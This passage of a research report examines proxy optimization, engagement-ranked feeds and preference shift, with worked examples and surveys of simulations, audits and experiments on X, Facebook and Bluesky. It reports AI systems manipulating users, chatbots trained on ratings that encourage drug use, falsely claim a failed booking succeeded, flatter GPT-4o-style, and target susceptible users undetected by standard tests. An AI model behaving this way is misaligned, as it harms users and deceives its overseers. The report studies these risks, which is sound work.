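El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a very simple recommender whose user gradually comes to want whatever it has already shown. The platform chooses among 100,000 versions of the recommender by testing them on a model of the user that underestimates this drift. Across all versions, test results and real results had a correlation of 0.8. The version that tested best scored 61,099 on the test but only 986 with the real user, while the best version would have scored 56,539 with that user. The scoring formula exaggerates the contrast, because a single perfectly matched recommendation would score 100,000 points, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't present the simulation as compelling evidence. Still, a platform that checked only the correlation would have had little reason to expect this failure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that people need to validate a proxy under the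 optimization pressure they intend to apply, since a correlation among past outcomes doesn't show what will happen when somebody chooses policies to maximize the proxy.

### What the proxy leaves out

Optimizing a measure can also do harm when the measure is accurate about everything it counts, because it doesn't count everything. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world with several attributes that people want more of. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. A machine changes the world step by step to raise a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes. In their illustration, the designers of a feed care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers include only revenue and engagement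 quality in the proxy.

A smaller example makes the mechanism easier to follow. Let *a* be revenue, *b* engagement quality and *c* community well-being, and let them share a budget of 3 units of users' attention, so that a + b + c can't exceed 3. True utility is

U = ln a + ln b + ln c

The logarithm gives diminishing returns, since going from 1 to 2 adds as much as going from 2 to 4. It also falls without limit as a quantity approaches zero, so no amount of revenue can make up for a complete lack of well-being. The proxy is ln a + ln b.

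| a | b | c | Budget used | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 2.6 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.45 | −0.25 |
| 1.45 | 1.45 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.74 | −1.56 |

The first step uses up 0.4 units of idle attention, and everybody gains. After that the budget is full, and any further rise in *a* and *b* has to come out of *c*. An engineer who watches only the proxy sees three improvements in a row. The proxy can never get above 0.81, its value when *a* and *b* are both 1.5, so destroying the last tenth of a unit of well-being raises it by less than 0.07, while true utility falls without limit.

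Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the machine converges, every attribute outside the proxy will be at its lowest possible value. If an unmeasured attribute *c* were above its minimum, the machine could raise its score by converting a little *c* into *a*, which the proxy measures, so it would not yet have converged.

An attribute at its minimum isn't necessarily a disaster, so their main theorem gives the conditions under which true utility is sure to fall below any level one cares to name. First, any large enough change to the world, in any direction, must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. (Mathematicians call the corresponding property compactness. Diminishing returns on every attribute are enough to guarantee it, given some technical assumptions.) Second, at least one attribute that the proxy omits must be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions the result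 holds for any method of optimization, and for any choice of attributes that leaves something out. (Their model lets attributes go far below zero, whereas the logarithm puts the bottomless drop at zero.)

### Floors and starting points

Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* (forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*) that the second condition is demanding. Suppose community well-being can't fall below 0.5, perhaps because people have friends and clubs outside the feed. The machine then stops at the third row of the table, where true utility is −0.25. Users are worse off there than in the second row, but better off than at the start. In this example, any floor above about 0.37 leaves them better off than at the start. The theorem establishes what would happen if the floors were low enough, but someone still has to find out how low they are.

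Even in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own feed example, the loss is limited. The budget caps the sum of the squares of the four attributes at 100, so pushing diversity below zero would use up budget instead of freeing it. The proxy is highest with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement quality and none of the other two. The four attributes then total 14.1, nearly a third less than the 20 that an even split would give.

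Neth also thinks the first condition is too strict, because it excludes any utility scale with a lowest possible value. Compressing the example's utilities onto a scale from 0 to 1 would not change how the states rank. The machine would do the same damage, but the theorem would no longer apply.

Neth therefore offers two weaker conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if every best achievable state contains more than the minimum of some good that the proxy omits. A machine that maximizes the proxy then can't reach the best state. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted good is above its minimum today, and every achievable state with that good at its minimum is worse than today. In that case, maximizing the proxy ends up worse than doing nothing. With the floor at 0.5, the example satisfies Minimal Balance. Whether it satisfies Actual Balance depends on the starting state. Maximizing the proxy improves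 the badly run platform in the first row but harms the well-run one in the second.

Some proxies omit a good and still do no harm. In one of Neth's examples, true utility is *x* + 2*y*, the budget caps *x* + *y* at 5, and the proxy counts only *y*. The machine puts everything into *y*, as a perfectly informed person would, because *y* is always worth twice as much as *x*. A harmful proxy has to omit something that people wouldn't give up entirely.

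All these results concern the long run. They don't show how soon the decline begins, and a company that stops optimizing before then may get only the benefits.

### Ways to keep a proxy safe

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that three remedies work within their model. The simplest is to forbid the machine from changing any attribute outside the proxy. In the example, *c* stays at 1, and the machine divides the other 2 units between *a* and *b*. It reaches the best possible state, partly because *c* happened to start at the right level. In practice, designers would have to protect a large set of attributes that they may not be able to list.

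Another remedy is to keep changing the proxy so that it counts whatever people currently care about most, measured by how much utility a little more of the budget would add. In the example, this is 1 divided by the attribute. In the first row it is 1.25 for *a* and *b* and 1 for *c*, so the designers were right to leave *c* out. By the third row it is 0.8 for *a* and *b* and 2 for *c*, so they should have included it. Each revision improves matters as long as the machine doesn't waste resources or change the world too quickly for people to keep up. A machine that might waste resources could destroy a great deal of *c* for a trivial gain in *a*, and the only safe policy would be to switch it off at once.

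The third remedy combines the other two. At each step the proxy counts only the most and the least valued attributes, and the machine holds everything else fixed. Repeating this often enough leads to the best achievable state.

Neth objects that people use proxies because they can't measure everything they care about, but updating a proxy in this way requires measuring each attribute and its current importance. Neth makes a more modest suggestion, which is to optimize until things seem to be getting worse, then stop and look for a better proxy. This only requires being able to tell whether things are getting better or worse, though even that can be hard if the harm is delayed or has several possible causes.

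None of these remedies deals with people who game the measure. For that, Manheim suggests keeping the metric secret, randomizing it, combining several metrics, or choosing the metric after people have acted. Secrecy tends to undermine trust. X has instead published its weights, which helps both outside critics and people who write posts to get easy replies. X does combine dozens of predictions, which makes it harder to game them all. But nearly all of them are predictions of what users will do in the app, so they may well leave out the same things.

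### Does harm need a strong optimizer?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that competence is what makes a flawed goal catastrophic. A robot with an untrained neural network knows nothing about the world or its owner's wishes, so it just falls over. A superintelligent robot with a randomly chosen goal understands the world perfectly and rearranges it into something nobody wants. Marklund and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that a sufficiently capable system with almost any fixed goal defined by outcomes will cause a catastrophe, unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they value. If the designers limit its capability by the right amount, the same flawed goal produces valuable results.

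The three-attribute example needs only an omitted good, a shared budget and enough persistence to produce a loss. Even a crude process that moved a hundredth of a unit at a time from *c* to *a* and *b* would reach the last row. This is consistent with Marklund and colleagues' account, which explains catastrophe rather than loss in general. The size of the loss depends on the floors, and capability matters most there because a capable system can find ways around whatever was protecting the omitted good.

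A feed ranker can remove careful reporting from a feed entirely, but it can't stop anyone from buying a newspaper, so the harm from what the feed leaves out may be fairly limited. A general agent seeking more of people's attention could try to undermine newspapers too. Even without such an agent, the harm could grow if newspapers also began to choose their stories by clicks, or if years of ranked feeds changed what readers wanted.

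## Can a system with no plan learn to change its users?

Stuart Russell exaggerated when he said that social media algorithms had destroyed NATO, but he had a specific mechanism in mind. In his 2021 Reith Lectures for the BBC, quoted in the New Statesman (2021), he argued that algorithms built to maximize clicks had learned to make users more predictable. This, he said, worked better than the method people tend to assume they use, which is to learn what each user likes and supply more of it. A feed can reliably get clicks from users it can predict, and users with more extreme preferences seemed easier to predict.

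In an interview with the World Economic Forum, Russell said that an algorithm of this kind has no idea that people exist. It has only a click history for each user, perhaps the last thousand items and whether the user clicked on them. Training produces a rule that uses this history to choose the next item, and Russell said it tunes the rule to raise the rate of clicking over the long term. If some sequence of posts makes people click more later, training will favour that sequence. The result would be a *preference shift*, a change, caused by what the system shows, in what a user wants or responds to. Russell thinks the companies didn't intend this. He conceded that the evidence was "not conclusive", since the companies keep the data to themselves, and that his claim about manipulation rests on mathematical models.

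The main objection is that most feeds don't optimize anything long-term. *Ranking by engagement* (2023), a note on social media platforms, points out that most feeds, like X's, order posts mainly by the user's predicted reactions to each one. Researchers call a system *myopic* if its training counts only the immediate result of each choice. If a post shown today leads to a click next week, a myopic ranker gets no credit for that click, so its training doesn't reward it for changing users.

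Some recommender systems are exceptions because they use *reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries out actions and training strengthens those that lead to more reward, including reward that arrives later. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, describe this as a growing trend, with work at YouTube and Meta that has improved results on real platforms. Russell's account may therefore fit some deployed systems, though probably not the typical feed.

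### Five days and two kinds of post

An invented example shows why the time horizon matters. A feed shows a user one item a day for five days, and each item can be either balanced or provocative. The user clicks on balanced items 60% of the time. The user clicks on the first provocative item 50% of the time, but seeing it raises the rate for later provocative items to 80%.

A myopic system compares 60% with 50% on the first day and picks the balanced item. The click probabilities are the same on the second day, so it keeps picking balanced items, for an expected 5 × 0.6 = 3.0 clicks over five days. A system that maximizes clicks over all five days picks provocative items throughout, for an expected 0.5 + 4 × 0.8 = 3.7 clicks. Even a two-day horizon is enough to favor provocative items, which yield 1.3 expected clicks compared with 1.2 for balanced ones.

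Russell's mechanism also requires feeds to change people enough to make up for the clicks lost along the way. If the first provocative item raised the later rate only to 62.5%, both systems would have 3.0 expected clicks, and with any smaller effect the balanced items would yield more.

A myopic system can also change the user by accident. Suppose it shows one provocative item, at random or because of a bad prediction, and the user's click rate for such items rises to 80%. From then on the myopic choice is provocative too, even though the system had no incentive to cause the shift.

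### What a five-day test selects

Now suppose that a company is choosing between two versions of its ranker, and that both are myopic. Version A predicts the click rates correctly. Version B has a fault that makes it predict 62% for a first provocative item, so it shows one on the first day. The company runs an A/B test and adds up the clicks per 100 users:

| End of day | Version A | Version B |
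|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50 |
| 2 | 120 | 130 |
| 3 | 180 | 210 |
| 4 | 240 | 290 |
| 5 | 300 | 370 |

The company keeps A if it stops after one day, but B if it waits for five days, which looks like the more careful procedure. B wins because it changed its users, although neither version looks ahead. Random noise is unlikely to hide the gap of 0.7 clicks per user, which would have a standard error of only about 0.015 with 10,000 users in each group.

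Retraining can then make the fault permanent. In B's logs, users clicked on 74% of the provocative items they saw. If the new model doesn't distinguish new users from those who have already seen such items, it will predict a 74% click rate for everyone and show provocative items to each new user from the first day.

Real platforms do look at long-run results. According to *Ranking by engagement*, experiments consistently find that users with engagement-ranked feeds spend more time on a platform and are substantially more likely to keep using it than users with chronological feeds. These results don't show that the ranker changed anyone, because people might return to a feed that suits the tastes they already had.

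### Selection among short-sighted learners

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether an outer loop can undo a learner's short-sightedness. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a system causes in the data it receives. They call an incentive *hidden* if the learner behaves as though it weren't there, and *revealed* if the learner would act on it after enough training. A ranker can therefore be safe for a reason its makers don't know about, and they may remove that reason by changing the training method.

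Krueger and colleagues began with two environments simple enough that they could be confident a learner would act on any incentive revealed to it. In one, a program had to predict two random quantities, each averaging zero. The best guess was zero for both, but a guess above 0.5 for one made the other easier to predict next time. In the other, an agent repeatedly played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting gained it half a point in the current round but lost it a full point in the next, so an agent that always defects averages −0.5 points a round, compared with 0 for one that always cooperates. They set the agent to count only the current round, so it should always defect.

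Ordinary learners almost always behaved as intended. The researchers then kept the same measure of success and changed only how they selected among learners. They used *population-based training*, in which many learners train in parallel and copies of the best-scoring fifth regularly replace the worst-scoring fifth. Many of the resulting learners cooperated with their future selves, although each still optimized only its current reward. Large populations and frequent selection made this more common.

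In one variant with no selection, the agent still cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between consecutive moves. An agent that tends to repeat its last move usually cooperates right after it has already cooperated. Scores are high at that point, so cooperation looks better than it is. The retrained ranker makes a similar mistake when it assigns provocative items a 74% click rate for every user.

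The paper also describes a toy news recommender. Showing an article to a type of user always raised that type's interest in the topic, and how often users visited depended on how much the top article interested them. With selection among 20 learners, predictions became accurate sooner, but users' interests drifted faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. Among learners with accuracy above 60%, selection also produced more drift for the same accuracy. The drift was present "by construction", in the paper's words, so the experiment can show only that selection increased it.

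A platform's A/B tests resemble this procedure, but they usually compare fewer candidates, and engineers decide which to build. If Krueger and colleagues are right about population size and frequency, a company that automatically tests thousands of variants should worry more than one that tests a few.

The proposed remedy was to keep moving each learner to a different copy of the environment, so that it couldn't benefit from changes it had made. In the five-day example, if the company gave version B new users every day, B would get 0.5 clicks a day, or 2.5 in total, and would lose to version A. The remedy worked well in the simple tests but not in the recommender, so a platform couldn't rely on it.

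### Systems trained to look ahead

With reinforcement learning, the recommender itself optimizes over a long horizon. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) simulated a recommender that showed each user 30 political articles in sequence, choosing each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. One of the five simulated users, the "strong left" user, began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others. Showing a partisan user an article from the opposing side raised their chance of clicking on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%.

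The recommender was trained with Q-learning, which estimates how much reward will eventually follow from each action in each situation. Here a situation consisted of six counts: for each source, how many articles the user had seen and how many of those they had clicked on. With a left-wing user, the trained system typically started with centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the user's leanings. It then showed mostly right-wing articles, which the user rarely clicked on but which made them more partisan. In the second half of the sequence, it showed mostly left-wing articles, which drew clicks. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed centrist articles to the centrist user, whom it couldn't polarize. The same pattern appeared with partisan users who weren't included in training.

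When the system runs, it only looks up which of three actions has the highest estimate. Its behavior may well look planned to an observer because training passed rewards for later clicks back to the earlier choices that led to them. The system is a narrow proxy optimizer by this report's definitions, and it learned to manipulate users in the simulation.

Under Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, a system exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations didn't affect later preferences. The company's A/B test meets this definition, because if provocative items had no effect on users, version B would earn 2.5 clicks and the company would keep A. Version B itself doesn't meet it, because its fault would make it show provocative items in either world.

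A crude rule earned about as many clicks as the trained system. It recommended the first ten articles at random, then stuck with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly arrived at the manipulative strategy when a mostly harmless one would have done nearly as well. The result also suggests that a company in this situation could forbid the manipulation without losing many clicks.

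Carroll and colleagues used a different model of the user. They represented tastes as directions on a circle and started every user near the same point. Borrowing an idea from economics, they had each user drift towards tastes that the user expected the feed to satisfy. They also made users' choices less random in some parts of the circle, so that a recommender could score higher by leading users there. The long-horizon recommender pushed users strongly towards one region, and a myopic recommender pushed them the same way, but less.

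The long-horizon system scored 7.49 for engagement and the myopic one 5.71, so a company that measured only engagement would have seen a 31% improvement. When Carroll and colleagues scored the same items by the users' initial tastes, the order reversed, with 1.99 for the myopic system and −0.08 for the long-horizon one. Users had come to value a feed that would have been worth nothing to them at the start.

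### What the simulated users can't do

In all three studies, the researchers decided in advance that recommendations would change users, then tested whether training would lead the system to exploit this. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setup in which the long-horizon system would act on its incentive. Kasirzadeh and Evans based their polarization effect on research by Christopher Bail and others on exposure to opposing views, but they call their version greatly simplified. None of their users changes for any reason outside the feed. Sparr's 2022 thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, extended this work to recommenders that somebody deliberately rewards for manipulating users. Sparr doesn't claim that this is happening, or even that it is possible with present methods.

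The simulated users also never suspect the feed or try to influence it. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models a user who responds by clicking less and less, eventually stopping altogether, and finds that this can prevent long-run drift in the user's opinions. Giving up clicking is worthwhile only for someone who cares enough about keeping their original opinions.

A less drastic defence is to train the feed, for example by ignoring tempting posts so that it stops offering them. This means giving up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models a user whose impulses conflict with her considered interests. In the model, she can steer the algorithm only if she looks far enough ahead, and how far depends on the kind of user she is. Otherwise, the algorithm steers her towards its own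 objective. Many people don't look that far ahead when they use their phones.

A change in which users stay can also look like persuasion. *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user. Both types like a popular category about 80% of the time. The first type likes a more divisive category 95% of the time, but the second type likes it only 10% of the time. The popular category is the better choice for the next recommendation. But if users leave after the first item they dislike, the divisive category produces more liked items per user, an average of about 9.6 against 4.0. Most users of the second type leave immediately, while those of the first type tend to stay for a long time. The platform's average user would then have very different tastes, although no individual's tastes had changed.

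### Which changes are welcome?

Some preference shifts are harmless or even welcome. People take up jazz or lose interest in celebrity gossip, and some are grateful to a recommender for helping. Carroll and colleagues therefore didn't try to prevent all change. They added two terms to the recommender's objective that rewarded it for choosing items users would also have valued with their original tastes and with the tastes they would have developed from random recommendations. They treated random recommendations as a stand-in for natural change.

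With these terms, the long-horizon system's score, measured by users' original tastes, rose from −0.08 to 6.21, but its engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28. That is a loss of about 30%, and it leaves the system with less engagement than the unpenalized myopic one. The paper calls the loss slight, but a company that depends on advertising might disagree.

Nobody can observe a real user's tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from records of what users had seen and chosen. This model overestimated the combined score of the unpenalized long-horizon system, putting it at 8.91 when the true value was 6.33. But it still ranked that system below the penalized one, which may be enough to warn a company before it releases a recommender.

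Ashton and Franklin object that a random feed is a poor guide to which changes are acceptable. They think a recommender would have to know users' *meta-preferences*, their preferences about their own preferences. One of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, so he would welcome a feed that changed his taste. Someone with a guilty pleasure might want help losing it. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system could ask for consent before showing material likely to change a user, somewhat as film ratings warn viewers. They acknowledge that a recommender might then start to influence the meta-preferences as well.

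*Constructive Alignment* (2026) instead proposes limiting how far a person's preferences under a proposed system can differ from those they would develop under a baseline, both at each step and in total. Suppose provocative items could gain at most 5 percentage points a day and 10 in total. In the five-day example they would get 0.5 + 0.55 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.85 clicks, fewer than the balanced items, so the incentive would disappear. Someone would still have to choose the baseline and measure the change, and a limit on the size of the change would apply equally to the mushrooms and the guilty pleasure.

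### Chatbots trained on approval

Researchers have also used language models to test what happens when training rewards a system for users' reactions. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot already trained to avoid harmful answers. They collected its conversations with simulated users, retrained it on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and repeated the cycle. The simulated users were also language models, mostly Llama-3-8B-Instruct itself.

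Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a user wanted to take drugs or commit violence and would reward encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage them. When a booking tool failed, the chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded or to question whether the trip was a good idea. In simulations where users asked whether to try something harmful and enjoyed it if they did, the chatbot learned to leave out the risks, because satisfied users gave better ratings later in the conversation.

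Only the last case closely matches Russell's claim, because the chatbot gains by changing what the user does. The flattery mostly exploits a weakness the user already has. None of this behaviour needed a long horizon, since it appeared in conversations of only one or two steps. With up to ten steps, training became unstable and the behaviour didn't get much worse.

The chatbot also learned to target susceptible users. In the therapy conversations, the researchers made only 2% of users willing to reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot identified them from cues in their background information and gave everyone else appropriate advice. A reviewer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none from that 2%. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't detect the change either. Adding safety examples, even until they made up three-quarters of the training data,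 improved the test scores but had little effect on the behaviour. Filtering out harmful conversations worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the chatbot switched from lying to subtly discouraging the user from booking.

Williams and colleagues gave some of their models a hidden scratchpad to reason in. There, the models nearly always presented the harmful advice as good for the user and rarely stated a harmful motive. The researchers draw no firm conclusions about intent, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

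These experiments used no real users, and the chatbots are not narrow systems. They can interpret a stranger's life story and write a persuasive reply, while a feed ranker can only reorder what other people have written. The results are therefore evidence that the training signal can reward exploitation without anybody intending it, but much weaker evidence of what a narrow system could learn to do with that signal.

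In a real case, OpenAI released an update on 25 April 2025 that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, markedly more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began to withdraw the update three days later.

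The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that the changes weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Some testers had felt that the model was slightly "off", but *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI launched it because it did well in A/B tests. The outer loop had selected the worse version, much as in the five-day example, though here the problem was what users liked immediately. OpenAI's account describes how the model behaved but doesn't establish that the model changed what anyone wanted.

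*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), on OpenAI's forum, reproduces the company's explanation that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* notes that many critics of social media similarly want platforms to optimize for long-term value. But in the five-day example, the longer test favoured the version that changed its users. A company that tries to fix flattery by maximizing how often people return may reward its system more for changing them. Asking people months later whether they are glad they used the system would be better, though those whose tastes had shifted might sincerely say yes.

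## How much do feeds change what people see and think?

Simulated users change because a programmer wrote a rule that makes them change. To learn whether real users change, researchers have to record or alter real feeds, and much of the best work of this kind dates from 2023 or later. It bears on four claims that people often conflate. There is strong evidence that ranking changes what users see, decent evidence that it slightly changes some of their opinions, only indirect evidence that those changes last, and very little evidence about whether they affect whole societies.

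Most of these studies compare a ranked feed with a reverse-chronological one, which shows the newest posts from followed accounts first. They report differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much people or posts vary. On a bell curve, a rise of 0.1 standard deviations takes someone from the middle of a group to about the 54th percentile, and a rise of 0.5 takes them to about the 69th.

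### What ranking puts in front of people

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-ranked feed would have shown each person, and the researchers separately collected the ten newest tweets from accounts they followed. Participants then answered questions about each tweet, with the two feeds mixed in random order.

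Readers judged the tweets in the ranked feed to be angrier by 0.47 standard deviations, and by 0.75 among political tweets alone. They also judged the tweets to be more partisan and more hostile towards their political opponents, both by 0.24. Readers' own feelings changed less. After reading tweets from the ranked feed, they felt angrier by 0.27, happier by 0.12, and worse about their political opponents by 0.17.

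Milli and colleagues expected the ranked feed to make people happier and less angry, because platforms test how well their rankers retain users, and people might prefer to return to a pleasant feed. This was the only one of their five main hypotheses that the data didn't support.

The chronological feed is a useful comparison because someone who follows angry people will see angry tweets in either feed. But the study covered only one point in time, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. The participants' judgements could also have been biased, although GPT-4 labelled the same tweets with broadly similar results.

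Later audits of X had similar results. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) collected the first 100 posts in both the algorithmic and chronological feeds of several hundred users in the summer of 2023. Posts from news organisations were 58% less common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological feed, while posts from political activists were 27% more common. Conservative posts were about 20% more common, and liberal posts about 3% more common.

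Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) used artificial users instead in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*. In the 24 days from the US election of November 2024, they ran 1,120 X accounts, each controlled by a language model with a fixed persona. The model read each post and chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. X's algorithmic feed again contained more toxic, polarizing and right-leaning material than the chronological one. It amplified right-leaning posts for both left-leaning and right-leaning personas, and showed right-leaning personas fewer left-leaning posts. Because artificial users have no opinions to change, this kind of audit can only measure what a feed shows people.

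Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research by Ferenc Huszár and others, which found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company in 2022. The rightward tilt may therefore come partly from which posts attract engagement rather than from anyone's politics.

Researchers can separate the effect of engagement ranking from an owner's preferences by building the ranker themselves. Brady (2026), in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, did this on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders supply their own feeds. *Nature* reviewed the plan before the experiment began, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), Brady's team randomly gave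 2,000 Democrats and Republicans one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 election. The feed that ranked posts by predicted engagement contained roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than a chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it.

Bluesky's users lean left and Musk doesn't own it, so engagement ranking can evidently produce more outrage without his help.

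### What people click on and what they say they want

Whether a platform gives people what they want depends on how one finds out what they want. *Revealed preferences* are inferred from people's behaviour, and *stated preferences* are what people say they want when asked. An engagement ranker relies on behaviour, and it succeeds by that standard, since Twitter's own experiments found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed.

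Milli and colleagues also asked participants whether they wanted to be shown tweets like each one they rated. Participants rated tweets from the ranked feed only 0.06 standard deviations higher than those from the chronological feed, and they rated the ranked feed's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The ranker was therefore selecting political posts that kept people on the site but that they were less likely to say they wanted.

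Feeds could instead rank tweets by people's answers. Milli and colleagues simulated this by keeping the ten tweets with the best answers from the roughly 20 each participant had rated. The resulting feed was happier, less angry and less partisan than the engagement-ranked one. But it became less partisan almost entirely by dropping tweets from the reader's political opponents. It also contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side.

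Ranking by stated preferences could thus show people more views they agree with than engagement ranking does. This is tentative because a real platform chooses from far more than 20 tweets and might find civil posts from the other side that users would welcome. Milli and colleagues also tried breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility to opponents, instead of at random. This greatly reduced hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side.

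### Switching the algorithm off and on

Until recently, the best evidence on whether feeds change opinions came from experiments during the 2020 US election. Academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. Andrew Guess and others reported that this changed how much political content people saw and reduced their use of both platforms, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or polarization. The same collaboration also tried removing reshared posts on Facebook and showing fewer posts from like-minded sources, and again found no effect on attitudes.

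Many people took these results as good news about algorithms, but another possible explanation is that ranked feeds had changed people's opinions years earlier, in a way that a few weeks of chronological posts couldn't undo. Testing this requires people who have not been using ranked feeds.

Gauthier and colleagues found such people on X, which let users choose between the two kinds of feed. About 24% of their participants were already using the chronological feed, and the rest were using the algorithmic one, X's default. In July 2023 the researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the feeds for about seven weeks and offered them $2.50 to keep to it and return for a second survey. X had no part in the study. The 4,965 people who completed both surveys form the main sample, and 85% of them said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

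The assignment created four groups:

| Percentage of each group | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Stayed algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8 | 82.1 | 80.5 | 78.9 |
| Gave priority to issues Republicans consider important | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Considered the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
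| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |

The first two columns show the effect of switching the algorithm on, and the last two the effect of switching it off. Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions about policy and current news into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved this index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching it off moved the index 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero.

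The small sample affects the "on" result more than the "off" result. Only 1,206 people began with the chronological feed, compared with 3,759 who began with the algorithmic one. The published significance level implies a confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06 for switching the algorithmic feed off. If switching it off had reversed the effect of switching it on, the index would have moved by −0.12, well outside that range.

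People's party identification, wellbeing and *affective polarization* (how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than towards the other) didn't change in either direction. A person could become more doubtful about Zelensky without becoming a Republican or disliking Democrats more. The change in opinion seems to have come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats largely unaffected, though the sample was too small to compare these groups reliably.

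### What stays after the algorithm is off

Gauthier and colleagues propose that the algorithm has a lasting effect by changing whom people follow. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed became 0.18 standard deviations more likely to follow conservative political activists, but no more likely to follow liberal accounts. Their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. There was no such difference before the experiment.

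A user who turned the algorithm off at that point would keep receiving much of the same material. The ranker shows a post that the user is likely to react to, the user follows the author, and the author's later posts arrive whether or not anything ranks them. The ranker doesn't need to predict anything beyond the initial reaction. This process is more ordinary than the one Stuart Russell described, in which a ranker learns through training to make users more predictable. The X experiment can't show whether training ever rewarded the ranker for changing users.

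Most audits compare a ranked feed with a chronological one, and the same mechanism complicates that comparison. If people follow accounts because a ranker once showed them those accounts, the chronological feed already reflects some of the ranker's influence, and the comparison understates how much ranking changes exposure over the long run. Milli and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own study.

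It also fits experiments in which people left a platform altogether, and so lost the accounts they followed as well as the ranking. Gauthier and colleagues note that people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less polarized. In 2020, deactivation reduced self-reported votes for Trump, though that result missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

But the evidence that the changes last is indirect, because no group in the X experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. The argument relies on people who had already been using the algorithm for some time, and in the table they look similar to the newly exposed users. For example, about 41% of both groups had a negative view of Zelensky, compared with 33% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. One would expect this if the algorithm had changed the long-term users' views earlier, but they may have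 had different opinions to begin with.

People who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, better educated and more likely to use X for news. Adjusting for these differences didn't remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues accept that unmeasured differences might explain part of it. For example, someone who dislikes algorithms enough to turn one off may also react more strongly when it is turned back on.

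Independent experts quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) considered the study rigorous but had reservations. Ramón Salaverría, a professor of journalism, said seven weeks was too short to measure the effect of years of exposure. Celia Díaz Catalán, a researcher at Madrid's Complutense University, pointed out that all the participants already used X often, so the results don't show how the algorithm would affect a newcomer. She added that it is unknown whether the effect grows or fades with time. Several experts warned against assuming that feeds in other countries would push people to the right.

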